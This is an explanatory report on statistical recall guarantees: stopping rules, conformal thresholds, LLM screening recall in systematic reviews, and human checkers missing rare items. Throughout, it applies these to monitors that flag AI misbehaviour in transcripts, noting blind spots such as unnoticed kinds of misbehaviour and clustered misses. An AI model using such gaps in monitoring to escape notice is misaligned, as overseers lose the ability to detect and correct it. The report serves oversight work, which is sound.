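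Newer software tries to save more work by accounting for how much better than random the ranking is. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) offers one such tool, Buscar, but warns that researchers have so far validated only the setting that matches the original test.

### Hiding known relevant items in the list

Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule uses a random sample labeled before the review starts, so no one has to sample the unread pool at the end. A separate team labels random items until it has a fixed number of relevant ones, and hides these labels from the main reviewers and the ranking model. The main reviewers can then read in any order, and they stop once they have come across a preset number of those relevant items.

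This works because each hidden item is a random relevant item, so it has a 95% chance of having turned up by the time the main review reaches 95% recall. As in the direct test of recall, it takes at least 59 items to bring the chance that all of them have turned up by then below 5%. Reviewers who wait for all 59 will therefore stop before reaching 95% recall less than 5% of the time, however good or bad the ranking is. If 1% of the collection is relevant, the separate team has to label about 5,900 random items to find 59.

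If reviewers must find every hidden item before stopping, a single wrong label can make them read almost the whole collection. When the team marks an irrelevant item as relevant, the model may rank it near the bottom, and the main reviewers have to keep reading until they reach it. Letting them stop with one hidden item still unfound requires 93 hidden items, which takes about 9,300 random labels.

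More generally, with r hidden items and a recall target t, Lewis and colleagues stop the review once reviewers have found j hidden items. They use the binomial distribution to find the smallest j for which reviewers have at least a 95% chance of having found fewer than j hidden items when recall reaches t. The table shows some of their values for a target of 80%. The last column follows from a formula in the same paper for the average position of the jth item in a random sample.

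| Hidden relevant items | Stop after finding | Average recall on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% |
| 30 | 28 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

The guarantee is at least 80% in all four rows. A larger sample reduces the overshoot, which can save a lot of reading because the last few relevant items are usually far apart. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of about 161,000 news articles. For a topic with about 3% of articles relevant, the worst of 100 runs with 14 hidden items stopped after about 152,000 articles had been reviewed. Of the sample sizes they tried, 129 hidden items required the least reviewing in the worst case. For a rarer topic, with 0.24% of articles relevant, 14 was the best choice, because finding each hidden item meant labelling about 410 irrelevant articles.

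An older version, from Cormack and Grossman, uses ten hidden items and lets reviewers stop once they have reached all ten. Cormack and Grossman calculated that this guarantees 70% recall. Lewis and colleagues show that the true figure is slightly over 74%, and that no other earlier rule they examined has a valid guarantee.

### Extrapolating from the finds

The guarantees above hold even if the ranking is poor, so they don't use the fact that relevant items usually become rarer further down the list. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023) argue in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* that reviewers who ignore this read more than they need to. Their method fits a curve to the rate at which relevant items have appeared so far and extends it over the unread part of the list. The area under the curve over that part is the expected number of relevant items left.

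Suppose reviewers found 80 relevant items in the first thousand, 40 in the second and 20 in the third. If the rate keeps halving, they can expect 10 in the next thousand, then 5, and a total of about 20 in the rest of a long list. Estimated recall is 140 out of 160, or 88%. The actual number left may be higher or lower than 20, but under the simplest model, a Poisson process, it will be 28 or fewer more than 95% of the time. Recall is then at least 83%, provided the rate does keep halving.

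Several curves may fit the same finds. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam compare four shapes, some of which fall more slowly and so imply more relevant items in the tail. They also use a Cox process, in which the rate is uncertain. But whichever version is used, the curve doesn't reflect relevant items that look unlike the earlier finds, a weakness of any extrapolation from passed-on items.

Yang and colleagues estimate how many relevant documents remain unread by adding up the model's predicted probabilities for all unread documents. A thousand documents with a probability of 3% each, for example, count as 30 relevant ones. A more cautious version adds a margin for chance variation. The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities, so it undercounts relevant documents that the model scores too low.

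A third kind of extrapolation, AutoStop, is closer to sampling. It draws documents at random but is more likely to pick those high on the list, and it corrects for this by giving more weight to relevant documents that were unlikely to be drawn. The estimate is correct on average. Bron and colleagues note that the calculation needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and that this grows with the square of the number of documents. Their own rule, described in a later section, compares which documents several models find.

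### Why checking again and again can void a guarantee

If reviewers re-estimate recall after every batch and stop as soon as an estimate reaches the target, their actual recall tends to fall short of the target, because they are likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too high.

Lewis and colleagues prove this with a simple collection in which every document is relevant, so reviewers reach 50% recall when they have read exactly half. Suppose they hide ten random documents and stop when they have found five, because the estimate is then 50%. On average, the fifth of the ten lies 5/11 of the way through the collection, so average recall is about 45%, even though the estimate is always 50%.

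Drawing a fresh sample for each check doesn't help, because every check is another chance to pass by luck, as in Roitblat's procedure. Lewis and colleagues therefore also reject a common practice in legal review. Reviewers sample the unread pool and stop if they find nothing relevant. Otherwise, they add the sample to the model's training data and continue.

The rule with hidden items avoids the problem because reviewers decide in advance which find will end the review. They can check the count as often as they like, since checking doesn't change when that find occurs.

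Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test is less clear-cut. Reviewers apply it after every item, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't deal with repeated testing formally. But a million samples were simulated across six scenarios, and in every scenario the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%. The example with 95 finds suggests why the error stays so low. If exactly six relevant items are left, reviewers stop too early only if they read about 3,900 random items without finding any of the six. Once they find one, recall is 96 out of 101, which is above 95%, so stopping is no longer a mistake. The shortcut tries many starting points after every item and treats a ranked list as a random one, so this reasoning doesn't extend to it, and the case for it rests on experiments.

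### How the rules compare

In 2024, Callaghan and colleagues called for proper tests of stopping rules. They counted 46 software tools for screening, many of which ranked abstracts, but found no agreed way to decide when to stop. Many published claims about saved work came from replays in which the researchers already knew the best stopping point. Callaghan and colleagues wanted authors to make such claims only if their study included a stopping rule.

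They also say that a rule should let users choose the recall target and give a level of confidence that they have reached it. Users should not need to know the outcome in advance to choose its settings well. A rule with 95% confidence should stop before reaching the target in at most 5% of trials, ideally for every combination of collection, model and target. Among the rules that pass this test, reviewers should choose the one that saves the most work. The group wanted review guidelines and software to adopt such standards. The handbook of Cochrane, the main publisher of medical systematic reviews, did not recommend early stopping as of version 6.4.

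Repke and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, using 81 collections that people had screened in full. The collections averaged 3,600 records, about 5% of them relevant. They simulated 223 ranked screenings, each starting with 500 random records, and applied 15 stopping rules with many different settings. With perfect hindsight, reviewers could have stopped at 99% recall after reading about half of a typical collection. The table gives results for a 95% target where the rule accepts one.

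| Rule | Screenings that missed the target | Mean recall | Recall in the middle 80% of screenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Hidden relevant items | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's probabilities, with a margin | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Countdown from a random sample | 51% | 89% | 70–100% |
| Curve of the rate of finds | 60% | 53% | 2–100% |
| Knee method | no target | 90% | 36–100% |
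| Fixed run of irrelevant items | no target | 34% | 0–100% |
| 2,399 documents plus 1.2 times the finds | no target | 99% | 96–100% |

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test was the only rule that always met its target at all four levels tried, from 80% to 99%. The two rules below it in the table missed occasionally, mainly at the 80% target, which the rounded percentages may not show. The rule based on 2,399 documents achieved its recall largely because many collections were small. Of the 81 collections, 37 had fewer than 2,399 records, so reviewers would have read those in full.

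The curve of finds did poorly in Repke and colleagues' tests, but in Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's own experiments their method reached the desired recall in most cases without excessive reading. Repke and colleagues used different rankings, with a random start and frequent plateaus, which a smoothly falling curve may fit badly. Callaghan and colleagues had warned that results could depend on the experimental set-up in this way.

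The winning rule tends to stop reviewers late. In more than half of the screenings, they would have read over half of the records that came after the ideal stopping point. Repke and colleagues found that accepting a lower level of confidence cut this extra reading by 23% on average without causing misses. The rule with hidden items also stopped reviewers late, and its results leave out the reading needed to find those items, which averaged about 300 random records for an 80% target.

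The perfect score calls for caution. Müller-Hansen co-wrote the study and co-invented the test, as the paper discloses. The study applied the rules to rankings computed in advance, so it must have tested the shortcut rather than the version with random reading. Even if the 81 collections were a random sample, finding no failures among them would still allow a failure rate of up to 3.6%. That is within the promised 5%, but only for collections like these. The study excluded collections with fewer than 1,000 records and most of those with less than 1% relevant records. Harmful transcripts may be fifty times rarer than that, and none of these results shows how a stopping rule would perform when relevant items are so rare.

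Software developers have been slow to adopt these rules. Of the major screening tools that Repke and colleagues discuss, only NACSOS, which Repke helped develop, includes a statistical stopping rule. According to its manual, the makers of EPPI Reviewer, another widely used tool, still hope to add automatic suggestions of when to stop, with caution. Two proposals from 2026, *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, drop the recall target and have reviewers stop when more reading would not change the decision that the review informs.

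### Setting a threshold in advance

A stopping rule suits a fixed list, but a monitor keeps receiving new transcripts, and Lewis and colleagues leave growing collections to future work. The people who run a monitor usually set a threshold instead of a stopping rule, so that every transcript that scores above it goes to a reviewer. They can choose the threshold from labelled examples using conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*.

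The method begins with n relevant items that played no part in training the filter. For any threshold, some number m of these items score too low and would be missed. To keep the miss rate at or below α (alpha), the user picks the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the case where the next relevant item is missed. With 99 labelled items and an α of 5%, the threshold can miss at most four of them.

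The proof relies on symmetry. If the next relevant item comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The filter misses the item only if its score is one of the five lowest, which has a 5% chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any kind of error that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. In one experiment, they calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%.

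The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of labelled items that a user might have drawn. With 99 items, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. The guarantee differs most clearly from a recall guarantee when the user allows no misses among the labelled items. Conformal risk control then needs only 19 items for an α of 5%, but there is a 38% chance that recall is below 95%. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 59 items, the same number as in the rule with hidden items. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that decides which eye scans a model may handle without a doctor, uses conformal risk control and a second procedure that gives this stronger kind of guarantee.

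Users also have to check what the limit applies to. *RetinaGuard* limits wrongly accepted scans as a share of all scans. When relevant items are rare, a filter with very low recall can still meet such a limit, just as it can still have low elusion. To control recall, users have to measure losses among relevant items, as *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) does for spots on lung scans.

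The hardest condition to meet is that new relevant items resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new items together would not change their statistical properties. The polyp experiment met the condition by splitting one set of images at random. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the method to orders for synthetic DNA and deals with hazards from unfamiliar groups of organisms. An added error term weakens the guarantee for these hazards. A monitor's labelled examples will mostly be incidents that someone has already noticed, so a threshold set on them carries no guarantee for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

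Even an ordinary change of test set can lower recall. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, a conference abstract about systematic reviews, chose a threshold for high recall on one set of abstracts and got 83% recall on another. It did not use a conformal guarantee, so the result doesn't contradict the theory behind such guarantees.

Language models are now cheap enough to judge every abstract in a collection, which removes the need for a stopping rule. *Every record or rank and stop* (2026) tested this on 38 review topics, and the model kept 191 of 202 relevant records (94.6%). Most of the 11 it missed had abstracts that lacked the deciding term. Because the model in such a system reads every abstract, every relevant record it misses is one it read and rejected.

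## How often do AI screeners miss relevant studies?

Researchers have tested language models as screeners on many finished reviews, and published recall ranges from under 20% for some reviews to 100% for others. Most of the figures near 100% come from medical reviews with a few dozen eligible studies each, and from models released in 2024 or early 2025.

### Tests of 2026 models

In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The original reviewers had included about 360 of these papers. The models missed 59% of them on average, and the best, Qwen 3.6 Plus, missed 52%.

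Seven older models found 51% of the same relevant papers on average, and GPT-4o, from 2024, found 64%. These higher figures don't show that older models were better at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones, because Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than GPT-4o. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 passed on about 10% of the papers and GPT-4o about 26%. Since 21% of the papers were relevant, Claude Opus 4.7 could find at most about half of them. Three quarters of the papers it passed on were relevant, compared with half for GPT-4o. A user could try to make it less strict by telling it to keep doubtful papers. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the new models at low reasoning effort, and they treat those results as a lower bound.

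Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) reported higher recall in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. Their review covered what gaze means in social situations, and they confirmed 316 of its 1,131 records as eligible. GPT-5.4 found 82% to 83% of the eligible records and rejected more than half of all records. Gemini 3.1 found 84% of the eligible records but rejected only 43% of all records.

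Low recall also occurs outside software engineering. Huotala and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Behrouzian and colleagues on 1,000 abstracts from Cochrane reviews, in which GPT-5.1's recall ranged from 32% to 72%. Models from 2025 also differ in strictness. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro suits reviews that need high recall, while GPT-5 lets through fewer irrelevant records. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* reports accuracy near 90% for both models, but when most records are irrelevant, a model can be that accurate and still miss many of the relevant ones.

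### Older models, mostly on medical reviews

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on five medical reviews with a total of 181 eligible studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed two, Llama 3.1 missed five and Qwen 2.5 missed 33. The researchers had refined the prompt for each review, aiming for 100% recall, and told the models to reject a record only if the title or abstract clearly contradicted a criterion.

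The same models then read full texts, this time with instructions to reject a study if anything was unclear. Across the five reviews, recall ranged from 83% to 100% for Gemini, 93% to 100% for Llama and 67% to 90% for Qwen. This test also included the studies that each model had missed at the abstract stage. In a real review, a study would have to pass both stages, so overall recall could be lower.

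Three other tests of 2024 models report screeners that missed no relevant studies. In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* (2025), Oami, Okada and Nakada tested four models on five clinical questions about sepsis, and two found all 41 eligible studies. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (2025), Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues had three small models vote on the records of three reviews, and the majority vote kept all 80 eligible studies. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (2025), Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to pick out randomized trials from 6,377 records about diabetes, and it found all 210. Tran and colleagues call this a relatively simple task because the model only had to recognise a type of study.

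Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, report much lower recall. They tested two Llama models on 150 records that people had labelled, 80 of them relevant. Llama 3.3 found 54 of the 80 (67.5%) and Llama 4 Scout found 64 (80%). Wang and colleagues describe the sample as random, but 53% of it was relevant, while their screening process passed only 21% of the whole collection. Either the sample had a much higher share of relevant records than the collection, or the process missed most of the relevant records.

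In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to screen records for a single review. It found 91% of the eligible studies among 8,277 records. Their reported percentages are consistent with the model finding 31 of 34 eligible studies, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 98%.

The table brings these tests together. Some of its figures are calculations from the published counts.

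| Test | Models | Reviews | Eligible studies | Recall | Records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huotala and colleagues | Eight models from 2026 | 24 | about 360 | 33–48% | 83–90% |
| Figalová and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, records in batches | 1 | 316 | 82–84% | 43–58% |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 | 181 | 99% | 92% |
| Looareesuwan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 5 | 181 | 97% | 91% |
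| Looareesuwan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 5 | 181 | 82% | 97% |
| Oami and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 41 | 90–100% | 80–97% |
| Sciurti and colleagues | Majority of three small models | 3 | 80 | 100% | 66–91% |
| Tran and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 210 | 100% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 1 | 80 | 67.5% | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 80 | 80% | 52% |
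| Yamoah and colleagues | Small fine-tuned model | 1 | about 34 | 91% | 86% |

Only the first two rows describe models from 2026. The results for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the Llama models are out of date, but they still show how recall depends on the task and the instructions.

### Why the figures vary so much

The topic of the review often affects recall more than the choice of model does. Huotala and colleagues also ran nine models on the full set of 34,528 papers from the 24 reviews. Recall ranged from 42% to 66% across models, but from 15% to 82% across reviews. Recall in one review is a poor guide to recall in the next. Likewise, a monitor's recall for one kind of misbehaviour may be a poor guide to its recall for another.

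Recall also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026), Adam, Abosabie and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and tried each with three models from 2024 on four medical reviews, once with titles and once with abstracts. Over these 12,360 runs, recall averaged 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The worst prompt averaged 35.6% and the best 98.8%.

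Recall was high, but the average run rejected only 39% of the irrelevant papers. Short prompts with little information about the review gave the highest recall, while detailed prompts gave a better balance between finding relevant papers and rejecting irrelevant ones. A model can reach high recall by keeping nearly everything. In one of the reviews that Sciurti and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B kept 99.7% of the records that people had kept after reading abstracts, but it saved only about 13% of the reading.

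Detailed criteria can improve screening overall. Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models in *SciLitBench*. Prompts that spelled out both inclusion and exclusion criteria raised the models' scores by 28.8% on a measure that weights recall above precision.

But the way a system combines the criteria can lower recall. When Huotala and colleagues asked models to judge each criterion separately and computed the decision from the answers, recall fell from 41% to 38%. Under such a rule, one wrong answer is enough to exclude a relevant paper. If a model judged each of five criteria correctly for 97% of relevant papers, and its errors were independent, it would keep only 86% of those papers.

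Results also depend on how many records the model receives at once. In the gaze review, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both found fewer eligible studies when Figalová and colleagues gave them all the records together than when the records were split into several files.

Some criteria are hard for any reader to apply. One software review's inclusion criteria required that papers "do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs" (minimum viable products, early versions that companies release to test an idea). Huotala and colleagues reworded this as a plain exclusion criterion and spelled out the abbreviation. Agreement between the models on that criterion rose from 0.14 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. The researchers revised the criteria of seven difficult reviews in this way and removed rules about publication year or journal, which a model can't check from an abstract. Average recall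 for these reviews rose only from 12% to 17%, so unclear wording explains a small part of the misses.

Sometimes a record lacks the information needed to judge it. In the three reviews that Sciurti and colleagues used, between 7% and 14% of the records had no abstract, so the models had to decide from the title. In the 515-prompt test, recall averaged 86.6% with abstracts, which implies about 81% with titles alone. Even a complete abstract may omit the deciding detail, as most abstracts of missed studies did in the 38-topic test at the end of the previous section. A better model can't supply the missing detail, but a reviewer can instruct the model to keep doubtful records.

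Incomplete or mistaken reference answers can make recall look too low or too high. Some of the original decisions in the software engineering reviews may be wrong, or may have been based on more than the title and abstract. Two of the 24 reviews list no excluded papers. Huotala and colleagues doubt that such problems explain most of the misses. They cite another study in which the people who wrote the original reviews screened new papers themselves, and the models still did only moderately well.

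In the gaze review, the measured recall may instead be too high. Figalová and colleagues could confirm a study's eligibility only from its full text, which nobody read for 272 of the 1,131 records. They couldn't obtain 63 of these texts and never requested the other 209. Any eligible study among the 272 is missing from the recall calculation, so GPT-5.4's true recall could be lower than 82%, though it could also be higher if the model had kept some of those studies.

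Recall also depends on which human decision counts as correct. The majority vote of three small models kept just over 90% of the records that people had kept after reading abstracts, and all of the records that people included after reading full texts. The second figure matters more for the finished review, because people later exclude most of the records they keep at the abstract stage.

### Which studies do models miss?

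Looareesuwan and colleagues examined the missed studies and found that each model tended to miss different kinds. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to miss studies whose patients qualified only by inference. For example, it could reject a study of people over 70 for a review of adults, or a study of patients on osteoporosis drugs if their diagnosis wasn't stated. Llama 3.1 had trouble with comparison groups labelled "standard care" and with studies that used observational data to imitate a trial. Qwen 2.5 sometimes required every item on a list when any one of them would have met the criteria.

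These errors cluster. A model that doesn't recognise imitation trials will tend to miss them repeatedly, so a review could lose most of that evidence while its overall recall stays high. An audit sample drawn from all the rejected studies estimates the total number of misses, but it may contain too few of them to reveal the pattern. An overseer could likewise miss almost every case of one form of misbehaviour, even with a monitor that catches most misbehaviour overall.

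Running the same model again recovers some of the misses. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions, and 29 eligible studies appeared in only one run. Based on their recall figures, each run missed about 55 of the 316 eligible studies, and both runs missed about 41 of the same studies. If the misses had been independent, the overlap would have been only about 10. A second run would therefore have recovered about a quarter of the studies the first run missed.

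Different models may miss different studies, but they can also miss many of the same ones. Across nine models, Huotala and colleagues measured an average agreement of 0.86 on whether to include a paper. They warn that combining models helps little when the models agree with each other and are often wrong. However, most papers in the collection are irrelevant, so models can reach high agreement mainly by rejecting the same irrelevant papers, and the figure doesn't show how often they miss the same relevant ones.

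Combining models also requires choosing how to count their votes. Oami and colleagues kept a record if any of four models voted to include it, which improved recall but gave people more irrelevant records to read. Zabaleta and Lin looked for the best balance instead. On the measure that favours recall, a vote among their five strongest set-ups scored 0.808, compared with 0.786 for the best single set-up.

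### How much does a perfect score prove?

If a model finds all 20 eligible studies in a review, the direct test of recall described earlier puts its recall at at least about 86%, with 95% confidence. A model that misses one study in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. The smallest of the five reviews that Looareesuwan and colleagues used had 18 eligible studies in its test set. Two models found all 18, which supports a recall of at least 85%.

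When a screener finds every relevant study, a larger set of studies supports a higher lower bound on its recall. The bound is 93% for the 41 sepsis studies, 96% for the 80 studies in the majority-vote test, and 98.6% for the 210 diabetes trials. Oami and colleagues report a pooled recall of 94%, with a range of 81% to 98%, for the two models that found all 41 sepsis studies. These figures match a common pooling method that adds half a missed study to each of the five questions before averaging.

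These bounds apply to new studies only if they resemble the ones in the test. The 80 studies came from three reviews, and recall can vary greatly between reviews. Someone planning a fourth review has evidence from only three topics, however many studies each contained.

A perfect score can also be weaker evidence when researchers chose the system because it achieved that score. Zabaleta and Lin compared many combinations of models on a labelled test set and picked the most precise of those with 100% recall. This combination then screened 40,981 further records from the same search. It rejected 36,816 and passed on 4,165, of which people judged 1,767 relevant. People also checked a random sample of 500 rejected records and found two relevant ones.

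Scaling two misses in 500 up to a pool of that size gives an estimate of about 147 missed records and a recall of 92%. Because the sample contained only two misses, the 95% ranges are wide, at about 18 to 530 missed records and 77% to 99% recall. The combination was chosen for its perfect score, so part of that score may have been luck. The random sample gives a fairer measurement and required only 500 checks.

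At the full-text stage, Zabaleta and Lin again chose a system with perfect recall on a labelled test set. It rejected 27 of the next 812 papers, which saved people about 3% of the reading. Most of these papers were relevant, which left little for any filter to remove.

### When may a model exclude studies on its own?

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence publish systematic reviews or set standards for them. In 2025, they issued a joint position statement on AI, in which they support the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) recommendations. Under the statement, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the quality of the review. People must oversee its use and remain responsible for the result. They must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements, which includes deciding to exclude a study.

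The statement sets out principles but doesn't name a recall level at which a model may work alone. Oami and colleagues note that many researchers regard 95% as sufficient, but a review team can rarely show that a model reaches that level on their own topic. Showing it takes 59 eligible studies even if the model misses none, and only one of the five reviews in the test by Looareesuwan and colleagues had that many. If the team instead checked the rejected records, with about 20 eligible studies found and 10,000 records rejected, they would have to read more than three quarters of the rejected records.

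One argument for relaxing the requirement is that human screeners miss studies too. In the gaze review, the lead reviewer found about 82% of the eligible studies, as did a team of four assistants, and GPT-5.4 found at least as many. Requiring near-perfect recall from models would hold them to a standard that these people did not meet.

Human screening is also slow and expensive. Adam and colleagues cite estimates that an average review takes 67 weeks and costs about $141,000, and that screening takes up to a fifth of that time.

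Cheap AI screening could also reduce the number of relevant studies lost before screening begins. Reviewers normally use keywords to keep the number of records manageable. In the diabetes test, a standard keyword filter for randomized trials missed one trial that GPT-4o mini found, because the trial's title and abstract used only the abbreviation "RCT". Tran and colleagues put the model's cost at about $0.0005 per abstract, so screening all 179,000 records that PubMed listed for one month would cost about $90. A review that searched this widely might find more relevant studies overall, even if the model wrongly rejected a few.

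A model that had high recall on earlier reviews may have low recall on the next one, and the team may not notice. Figalová and colleagues prefer supervised use to letting models exclude studies alone, and Huotala and colleagues conclude that models can't yet replace human screeners. Looareesuwan and colleagues recommend their better models as support for a second reviewer. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (2026), Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues tested GPT-5 on full texts alongside two human reviewers, so people still read every study.

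The evidence supports different rules for different screening tasks. Recognising randomized trials is a narrow task with clear criteria, and researchers can test a model on hundreds of known examples before letting it exclude records. A review of what gaze means in social situations has no such test set in advance, and the best models tested on that review missed about one eligible study in six. For reviews like this, a team that lets a model exclude records alone should at least have people check a random sample of the excluded records and report the bound on recall calculated from that sample.

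## What if the people checking the sample make mistakes?

The audit bounds in the earlier sections assume that checkers never overlook a relevant item. Researchers have measured how often people miss items when they screen abstracts and, in more detail, when they search images for rare targets.

### How often do people miss relevant abstracts?

*Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (Gartlehner and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers screen records. Each of the 280 participants received 100 abstracts from one of two finished reviews, and together they made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. Single readers missed 13% of the relevant studies, with a 95% range of 9% to 19%. Pairs of readers missed 3%, but they also kept 31% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 21% for single readers.

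Experienced reviewers usually miss fewer studies. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) collected 23 screenings by nine professional reviewers. The median reviewer missed 5% of the eligible studies. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three. One of those three missed 11 of the 19 eligible studies in one review. Most of these tests compared one reviewer's decisions with those agreed by a pair, so a study that both members of the pair overlooked did not count as missed.

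*Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites benchmarks in which individual reviewers found between 47% and 90% of the eligible studies. In the more recent review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%) among 10,198 records. Their training included only five practice records.

*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reports an error rate of 10.76% across 25 reviews with 139,467 records. This rate counts both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions and divides them by all decisions, so it is not a miss rate. Only about 5.5% of the records were eligible, so wrong exclusions can account for at most about half of the errors. The rate also leaves out studies that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because those never reached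 the full-text stage, where someone might have noticed the mistake.

### People miss more when relevant items are rare

Relevant items are much rarer in an audit sample from a good filter's rejected pool than in any of these tests. Psychologists have found that rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, people searched pictures somewhat like baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

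*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among other objects. Half of them could not change their answers, and they missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth did and 31% when 2% did. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10% in the same three conditions. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target just after they have answered "absent" out of habit. They doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

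A test in a working clinic suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists did worse in the clinic, where they thought real patients depended on them.

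*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. Inattention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributes most misses of rare targets to it.

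Few of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets rarer than 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

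In the made-up stream of a million transcripts, about one rejected transcript in 9,900 is relevant, so a checker could read for weeks without seeing one. Reading a transcript takes longer than glancing at a picture and gives the checker more chances to reconsider, so rarity may have a weaker effect here. Still, a checker who recognised 95% of the relevant transcripts in a training set where half were relevant may recognise a far smaller share in an audit.

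### Correcting the bound

If checkers recognise at least a share s of the relevant items, the correction is simple. Suppose a share p of the rejected pool is relevant. Checkers will then mark at least s × p of the pool as relevant, on average. The audit's usual bound applies to the share they mark, so dividing it by s gives a bound on the share that is really relevant:

upper bound on elusion = bound assuming perfect checkers ÷ s

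In the earlier example with 70,000 rejected sentences, 300 clean checks give a bound of 1.22% at an error rate of 2.5%. If s is 0.9, the bound rises to 1.36%. The table shows the bound for other values of s. The recall column uses the earlier lower bound of 4,983 relevant sentences passed on and assumes that checkers never mark an irrelevant sentence as relevant.

| Share of relevant items recognised | Elusion is at most | Missed sentences, at most | Recall is at least |
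|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.22% | 856 | 85% |
| 90% | 1.36% | 951 | 84% |
| 70% | 1.75% | 1,223 | 80% |
| 50% | 2.44% | 1,711 | 74% |
| 27% | 4.53% | 3,169 | 61% |

The target in that example was at most 1,000 misses, which the audit can establish only if checkers recognise at least 86% of relevant sentences. Single readers in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues performed right at that limit. An auditor can make up for imperfect checkers with a larger sample. Keeping the bound at 1.22% takes about 334 clean checks if checkers recognise 90% of relevant sentences, and about 600 if they recognise 50%.

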